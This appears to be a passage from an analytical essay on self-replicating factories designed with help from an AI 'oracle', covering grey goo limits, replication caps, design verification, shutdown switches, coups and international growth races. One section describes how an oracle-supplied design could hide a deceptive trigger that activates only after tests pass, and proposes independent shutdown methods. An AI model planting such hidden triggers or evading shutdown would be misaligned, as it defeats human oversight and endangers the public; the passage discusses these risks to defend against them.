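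Some designers might even want their machines to evolve. Freitas and Merkle warn that evolving hardware would probably develop new abilities faster than centrally planned machines. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* considers whether to prevent self-replicating machines on the Moon from evolving. A holder who wants to stay in command has good reason to prevent it, since an oracle could supply improvements without random changes in the machines.

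### A limit on the number of generations

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes limiting how many times machines can replicate, much as telomeres limit how many times most human cells can divide. Telomeres are protective caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten with each division, until the cell stops dividing.

The counter limits the population only if building a copy lowers the parent's count as well as the copy's. Suppose the seed starts with a count of ten and every machine builds one copy a year. If the parent's count falls by one each time it replicates, and the copy starts with the same reduced number, the population stops at 1,024. If only the copy's count is reduced, the seed can keep building machines with a count of nine forever. After 20 years there would be 616,666 machines, all within ten generations of the seed, and the number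 would still be rising.

A counter can also break, or someone can reset it. Freitas and Merkle report that "terminator" technology, which was meant to stop genetically modified crops from spreading their genes, had only limited success. Von Tiesenhausen's plan includes a stronger measure. Factories dismantle their reproductive equipment once they no longer need it and use the parts for production. A software error alone couldn't restore that equipment. But the plan also allows factories to convert part of their production plant back for replication, so the limit would last only until someone ordered the conversion.

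Even a perfect generation limit would not stop existing machines from working. A thousand factories that had reached the limit could still make many weapons.

### Grey goo and the heat it would produce

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a fear that became known as grey goo. Freitas (2000) estimated how quickly this could happen in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. In theory, if a replicator of 70 million atoms copied itself every 100 seconds without obstruction, its descendants could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

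In practice, they would produce too much heat. Freitas assumed that the process would release 100 megajoules per kilogram. The Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so consuming it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If this took 19 months, it would add 10¹⁶ watts, or about 6 percent of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. The Earth's temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it has to radiate away. In Freitas's simplified model, which starts at 281 kelvin, the new temperature would be

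281 × 1.06^(1/4) ≈ 285 kelvin

This is a warming of about 4 °C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection. The table shows how much hotter the Earth would become if the replicators worked faster.

| Average temperature of the Earth | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks |
| 100 °C | 12 days |

Freitas gives about 20 months for the whole process at the lowest temperature. That may be too short, because the last doubling alone takes nearly that long in the table. McCluskey argued in a mailing-list reply that replicators that didn't have to avoid detection might spread faster than the heat limit suggests. Much more efficient machines could also finish sooner, though Freitas knew of no design for them.

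The most worrying case is airborne, dust-like replicators that feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight. Freitas calculated that the descendants of a single replicator could block 1 percent of the world's sunlight in 1.85 days and darken the whole sky three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final density, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours.

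Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario early enough for a defence. Against the airborne dust, a million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of tiny robots, which would sweep the air with fine nets. But people would have to build those robots in advance, using molecular manufacturing about as advanced as the threat. His calculations are good evidence that grey goo could not consume the world in an afternoon, but much weaker evidence that anyone could stop it.

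### Why deliberate misuse may be the greater danger

Grey goo is unlikely to start by accident because it would need several abilities that a factory doesn't. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the replicator would have to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry and interpret its own blueprint, break down random chemicals, and build new machines from the results. The tiny fabricators in a desktop factory could do only the last of these, and would stop working if removed from it.

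Phoenix and Drexler developed this argument in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004). They wrote that molecular factories need not move, use natural resources or change through mutation, and that nobody needs a free-living replicator to manufacture things cheaply. Building one would be very difficult and offer little reward. They considered military competition and arms control more important, because weapons would be easier to make and more likely to attract investment. They still thought governments should ban anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Freitas had earlier proposed an international moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, exempting computer simulations and biological work, which already had its own rules.

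Other writers thought even the guidelines overemphasized replication. Lewis (2009) called runaway assemblers a "red herring" and noted that the guidelines' 2006 version still prohibited autonomous replicators. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two desktop factories with the same range of products. One makes its own molecular building blocks from simple chemicals, while the other assembles ready-made blocks. The second could copy itself fairly easily because it only has to fit blocks together. The first might need a hundred times as much machinery to copy itself, but a hostile government would gain more from stealing it because it can make both the blocks and the second factory.

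This is a convincing argument against judging a machine's danger only by whether it can copy itself. But replication still determines how quickly one stolen machine could become a thousand. And if whoever commands the machines orders the weapons, the safeguards in this section would help ensure that the machines build them as instructed.

### Factories that stay in one place

*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) recommends a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control. Products could leave it, but the machines that made them would stay inside. Freitas and Merkle give the example of medical devices, which would be simpler and safer if a factory made them and they could not reproduce in the patient's body.

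Making the machines larger also reduces the number that could start to multiply on their own. Sitaker estimates that making the smallest self-replicating unit about the size of a piece of furniture rather than a cell lowers the risk by a factor of about a quadrillion (10¹⁵), because the same volume holds that many fewer units.

A conventional self-replicating factory would have most of these advantages. It would stand on a known piece of land and need roads, mines and a great deal of power. A thousand factories the size of NASA's 120-metre seed would cover nearly 12 square kilometres, about the area of Heathrow Airport, and after another ten doublings they would cover nearly 12,000. At one doubling a year, the holder would have months to respond to a serious defect, rather than the hours available with the airborne dust.

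However, the system's mining robots would have to travel, and some machines would have to prepare new sites. One precaution would be to separate digging from building, so that no robot able to leave the site could make another robot. The holder would also have to keep a working line of communication with the system. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle recount, a network of automatic factories keeps using up the Earth's resources after a war because the survivors can't tell it that the war is over.

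### Checking a design that nobody fully understands

All these safeguards depend on the factory doing what its design appears to specify. If an oracle supplied the design, the holder would have to check it, and no single person could understand all of it. Freitas and Merkle note that a modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000 different parts, each interacting with three or four others. Teams of engineers can check an aircraft by dividing up the work, but they also have a century of earlier aircraft to compare it with.

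The holder could first ask for a design that is easier to check, even if slower. It might use familiar components, one central source of commands, and fixed programs instead of a general-purpose AI. Freitas and Merkle expect replicators to be safer if their instructions are concrete rather than abstract. "Move this arm to this position", for example, is easier to check than "repair whatever is broken". The simpler factory would need more human help, but reviewers would be much more likely to understand it.

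Independent reviewers could then examine different parts of the design, perhaps with help from other AI systems. They would look for unexplained components and for changes that could turn off a safeguard. Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, recommended checking whether any likely single error could produce a different machine that still worked. But when the work is divided, a sensor, a radio and a piece of scheduling software might each pass review even though together they let the factory keep running after an order to stop. Another AI might notice the combination, or might have the same blind spot as the oracle.

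The holder could simulate thousands of faults, including lost signals and failed chips, without building anything. The simulation would test only the physics and situations that the programmers had included. Two simulations of the same device can also give opposite results, as the work on diamond tools showed. The holder would be unwise to rely on a simulator that the same oracle had written.

People could also build the system in stages, as the NASA team planned. Freitas and Merkle report that the team's factory would run by remote control before it became autonomous. At each stage, the holder could cut the signal, withhold an import and confirm that the machines stopped.

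The holder could then allow one copy and test it before allowing another. The copy should pass the same tests as the seed and match the original design. The holder would also need to see the copy make a copy of its own, which Freitas and Merkle call the fertility test. If replication took a year and each generation then waited three months for inspection, ten doublings would take twelve and a half years instead of ten. A holder who was not in a race could easily accept that delay.

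Testing a few copies would still miss rare faults. Suppose one copy in a thousand has a defect that makes it ignore the stop signal. A holder who tests ten copies has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Once the system has made 1,023 copies, the chance that at least one has the defect is 64 percent. Small tests also can't show what happens when a thousand factories share the same power lines and suppliers.

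Deliberate deception would be even harder to detect. A counter that can stop replication at the tenth generation could also trigger some other behaviour at that point, and every test of the first nine generations would look normal. Reviewers might still find the trigger by examining the design.

The holder should therefore have at least one shutdown method that the oracle did not design. Ordinary engineers could build each factory's power connection, with a manual switch outside the robots' reach, and test it regularly. This would work well for a factory that buys its electricity, but one that had full energy closure and built its own solar panels could keep running after being disconnected.

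## Who would gain power from a self-replicating factory

A manual power switch gives some control to whoever can reach it, and that may not be the oracle's holder. The people who build the seed, the firms that supply it, the owners of the land it stands on and the host country's government could each stop the project at some stage, or demand something for letting it continue. Most of them would lose that power as the machines took over their part of the work.

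### What each party can withhold

| Party | What it can withhold | When that power lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the oracle | The design, later improvements and operating commands | When someone else obtains them |
| Company that runs the oracle, if the holder only rents access | Further answers | When the holder has a complete, working design |
| Builders of the seed | Labour, skill and reports of faults | When one copy can build another without them |
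| Suppliers of chips and energy | Parts and electricity | When the system makes its own |
| Landowners | Sites and minerals | When the holder can easily go elsewhere |
| The state | Permits, export licences and legal protection | When the holder can move abroad or resist by force |

The factory's holder has the most to withhold at the start, but much of what they can withhold is information. A thief can copy the design without removing the original, so the holder might lose a monopoly without noticing.

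The builders briefly have strong bargaining power, because a strike that delays the seed also delays every later doubling. Together they could ask for a lot, although the holder could replace any one of them. They would be wise to ask for something that lasts, such as shares in the system or an independent operator for the shutdown switch, because a promise of future wages would be hard to enforce once the factories could run without their labour.

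Workers elsewhere might lose influence even as they grow richer. Trammell and Korinek find that self-replicating machines would sharply reduce labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall because total output would grow so quickly.

Electricity companies lose their leverage over whoever controls the factory once it has its own solar panels. Chip-makers would probably keep theirs longest, since chips are the hardest parts for the factory to make. But a supplier's refusal to sell matters only if whoever controls the factory can't buy from someone else.

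It is harder to tell whether landowners would gain power. In an interview posted by Robert Wilbin, David Duvenaud points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. A landowner with an ordinary patch of desert might do no better, because whoever holds the factory could choose another patch. But the supply of land can't grow with the number of machines, so owners of rare ores or well-connected sites might become more powerful each time that number doubles.

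The state can overrule most of the other parties, for example by forcing a landowner to sell or forbidding a supplier to deliver. Its power also lasts longer than the builders', because every new factory needs a site and the government can refuse permission for any of them.

### Why removing labour matters politically

People who seize power, or try to keep it, have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must collect taxes, and workers must keep the trains and power stations running. If enough of them refuse, the ruler usually has to compromise or leave.

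Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability. Rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". The comparison seems right about the danger, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the factories arrive matter a good deal.

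In the earlier staffing example, a thousand factories would need about 215 employees instead of 21,500 if limited AI workflows handled 99 percent of the questions and the rest were no harder than average. A ruler could watch and bribe 215 people, but not everyone in a national workforce.

Automated factories could make drones for a ruler, but they would not replace an army on their own. Something would still have to direct the drones, and soldiers who operate them can refuse orders. The ruler would gain more power by also having AI systems that obey every order.

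### Coups and the slow construction of the seed

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a scenario in which a small group stages a coup and uses obedient AI systems to automate the government and the wider economy. The group would then have unprecedented control and could block exports that would help other countries copy its technology, even if those exports would make its own country richer.

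A self-replicating factory would help such a group only after the seed worked, and the seed would be hard to build in secret. AI systems can plan a coup from a data centre that looks like any other. But a seed that takes 20,000 worker-years, as in the earlier example, needs several years, thousands of workers, any of whom might reveal the project, and a large site that police could easily close.

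People can see a building without knowing what it is for. Most of the workers who built the American atomic bomb plants in the Second World War did not know what the plants were for. A seed factory could pass as an ordinary machinery plant. The most important fact about it, whose commands the machines will obey, would be in software that few of the builders ever saw.

The slow seed phase therefore protects a country well against outsiders who want to take it over, but much less well against people who already govern it. A president could build the seed openly as an industrial or defence programme, with permits from their own officials, and would need to hide only a plan to misuse it.

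Plotters could also wait for a company or government to lawfully build a thousand factories, then seize the command centre and take control of them all. Splitting the authority to give commands among several institutions would make this harder. People would have the best chance of insisting on such a split while the project still needed their labour.

### How long rivals would have to respond

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* puts the value of American fixed assets, which are mostly buildings and equipment, at roughly $50 trillion. Suppose a holder starts with a seed worth $10 billion. The number of doublings it needs to match that total is

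log₂(50,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 12.3

with both amounts in billions of dollars. The table gives the time this would take with different starting sizes and doubling times. A doubling time of 1.2 years is at the slow end of Binder's main range for present methods. Six months assumes factories redesigned for robots, and two weeks is close to the estimate for an advanced solar power system alone.

| Starting value | Doublings needed | At 1.2 years each | At six months each | At two weeks each |
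|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 12.3 | 14.7 years | 6.1 years | 25 weeks |
| $100 billion | 9.0 | 10.8 years | 4.5 years | 18 weeks |
| $1 trillion | 5.6 | 6.8 years | 2.8 years | 11 weeks |

Starting with a hundred times as much money saves 6.6 doublings, which is eight years if the system doubles every 1.2 years but only about three months if it doubles every two weeks.

Rivals might ignore a small system at first. If they did so until it reached 1 percent of American assets, or $500 billion, it would still be 6.6 doublings short of the total. They would then have eight years to respond at the slowest rate in the table and about 13 weeks at the fastest. A government can pass laws, build its own factories or go to war in eight years, but it might not agree on the evidence within 13 weeks.

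Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Early on, a rich rival could catch up by spending more. A $10 billion seed factory would grow to $40 billion after two years, and a large state with the same design could build a $40 billion system of its own. After ten years the first system would be worth about $10 trillion, too much for anyone to match at once.

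Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a company could come to own more than the rest of the world, partly because governments would have strong reasons to step in. In its scenario, a company monopolises the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If each doubling took 1.2 years, the company would need to keep its monopoly for over ten years to overtake the rest of the world.

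The dollar totals are only a rough guide to power. Most American fixed assets are in housing, commercial property, shops and healthcare, which would be little use in an arms race. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts private equipment and structures, plus the public infrastructure that industry depends on, at about $34 trillion. Using that figure instead would reduce the growth the holder needs by only about half a doubling.

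What the system makes matters more. A system with the fastest-growing mix of industries, which is heavy in machinery, would match American machinery production when its total output was about a sixteenth of America's. That would be four doublings before its total output matched America's, or nearly five years earlier at 1.2 years per doubling. But a country with far fewer factories might still have nuclear weapons, and more machine tools would not make it safe to attack that country.

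### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If every country's economy doubles at the same steady rate, the leader's share of the world economy never changes. Forethought's argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. It uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

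Suppose one bloc begins with 60 percent of world output and another with 40, they don't trade or copy each other, and the larger one starts by growing at 5 percent a year. After 18 years the larger bloc's output is 600 and the smaller one's is 100. Less than two years later the figures are 6,000 and 118, so the larger bloc has 98 percent of the total. (The equation gives infinite output after 20 years, so it must fail before then.)

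A factory that copied itself without improving would not produce this result, because its doubling time would stay the same. The larger country would also have to use its size to improve the machines faster than its rivals could.

Trade among other countries raises the share of world output that a leading country needs at the start. The United States has about 25 percent, and if everyone else traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large. Forethought therefore thinks the leader would need more than half. It notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's rose by a similar factor, the United States would have about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

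A country might also pull ahead by saving more. Part 1 of Binder's series compares two economies of equal size that could both grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and grows at that rate, while the other consumes half its output and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second, and after ten years it would produce 55 times as much if nothing changed. Binder uses the example to argue that competition would push countries towards high savings.

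Authoritarian states may have an advantage because they can hold down consumption and override objections to new factories. The summary of Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that such regimes might have a structural advantage, and raises the question of whether one could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race. In earlier work on intelligence explosions, Forethought also expected countries such as China and the Gulf states to play a larger part if progress depended on physical production, because of their industry and more permissive regulation.

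The savings advantage would be small at first. In Part 2's model with half-year construction delays, a country that saves half its output instead of 30 percent doubles its energy output only a year sooner, and saving more than about 70 percent brings no further gain. Faster permits may be a greater advantage, but a democracy can speed up permits too, as many have in wartime. An authoritarian ruler might also hesitate to let any company or general control such a factory.

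The podcast summary also claims that having twice a rival's output could be like having technology 30 years ahead, enough for military dominance. Economies have historically doubled about every 30 years, but much of that growth came from better technology. A country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have twice as many tanks of the same design. That could still decide a long war, but it wouldn't give the country weapons its rival can't match.

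A lead on Earth would also shrink eventually, as the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest could make its lead permanent. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

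### Copying, embargoes and war

Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can study or steal each technology that the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting methods that other countries had developed. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart.

An advice-only AI makes it easier for other countries to copy a self-replicating factory, because the AI's advice is worth most where there are already workers and factories, and no one country has most of them. Forethought describes American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but American companies would then lose a lot of money, perhaps to Chinese competitors.

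A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become much rarer once AI systems do all the sensitive work, since nobody would be left to spy or take bribes. On that view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough lead and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Leaks may become rarer for software, but a seed built from an oracle's drawings is different because thousands of people have to read the drawings.

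An embargo would hurt most while the system still needed imported chips and precision parts. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output by two-thirds, so the leader's share of world output would stay the same. Forethought thinks a leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually. If the economy doubled every year or faster, a leader might accept a temporary loss to gain lasting dominance.

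Forethought excludes war from its analysis, but a frightened rival would consider attacking. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the factories, the rest would need 3.3 doublings to recover, which would take about four years at 1.2 years per doubling but under seven weeks at two weeks per doubling. Sabotage or bombing could therefore hold back a slow system for a long time, while a fast one might rebuild before the attacker had finished assessing the damage. Attacking the seed before it replicated would take much less force, but the attacker would have very little proof that it was a threat.

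Countries might also agree to slow down. Binder argued in Moorhouse's interview that competition makes restraint unstable, and he expects some country to allow the factories for the profits. Even if America and China both gave up the technology, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing it. His argument seems right for a promise nobody can check, but a limit that inspectors could check would be more stable, because a country that broke it might gain very little before the others found out.

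If a bloc set out to outgrow everyone else, some of its members could later use the same strategy against the rest. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop any part of its economy from breaking away.

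### What governments can do now

Governments can use existing laws to interfere with a seed by refusing planning permission or an electricity connection, and by stopping the export of parts. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can also cut off access to an AI model.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models late on Friday 12 June. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether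 they need to be able to check their users' nationality.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national-security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Binder links the order to the models' hacking abilities. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says that the department never explained the controls, which came after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

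This is good evidence that a state can stop an oracle from answering, at least when a company in its own territory runs the model and sends out the answers. The order would not have helped against a holder who had already saved a complete factory design or who ran a downloaded model on private computers. It also did not involve any physical plant.

The controls lasted 18 days, which is quick for a government. During a review of that length, a factory system that doubled every 1.2 years would grow by about 3 percent, while one that doubled every two weeks would grow to 2.4 times its original size. For the faster system, officials would need authority to stop growth before investigating.

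For a government, seizing the factory would be slower and legally riskier. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no power to do so. The government would also need people who understood the factory and had the means to command it. It would then hold the machines itself, so anyone who feared a private monopoly would have to trust the government instead.

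### Agreements that rivals could check

In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposes "structured transparency", a way for states to prove facts about their military capabilities without revealing everything. Inspectors could receive redacted records, or face limits on which questions they can ask and how often. AI systems could also search the private data and report only signs of a threat.

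An inspection system for factories might monitor a plant's parts deliveries and power use but report only whether the number of machine-building machines had passed an agreed limit. The two sides wouldn't have to show each other their designs, but they would have to trust the software. Drexler acknowledges difficulties with this trust, as well as with reliability and computing demands. Secret sites would be another problem, although a large factory would be hard to hide from satellites.

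Inspections are much less useful when factories can double quickly. Suppose two countries agree to expand their factories by no more than 10 percent a year, and one secretly grows at a continuous rate of 80 percent a year. If inspectors discover this after three months, the cheating country has about 19 percent more capacity than the other. If its factories doubled every two weeks instead, it would have almost 90 times as much. The countries would therefore need working inspections before either could build machines that fast.

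Drexler also argues that abundance would remove some reasons to fight. *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his book *Radical Abundance*, where he writes that countries could have no vital interest in "resources that are no longer scarce or important" and would depend less on export markets. He still worries that fast production could open sudden military gaps between countries. But he thinks the danger of terrorists having the same technology could encourage governments to cooperate.

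The economist Robin Hanson replies in that essay that people keep wanting more as they get richer, and that those with less energy or worse designs would still feel poor by comparison. He also finds no argument in the book for why molecular manufacturing should arrive suddenly. A commenter on Part 1 of Binder's series makes the related point that arms races can use up any amount of output.

Hanson seems right that abundance would not end competition, but Drexler's case doesn't require people to be satisfied. A country that can make steel and fuel at home has less reason to invade a neighbour for them, even if its people want larger houses. Abundance helps much less when countries arm because they fear each other, since each can build more weapons. They would need a way to see what the other side was building, and inspectors could start with the first seed, when there is only one site to visit.
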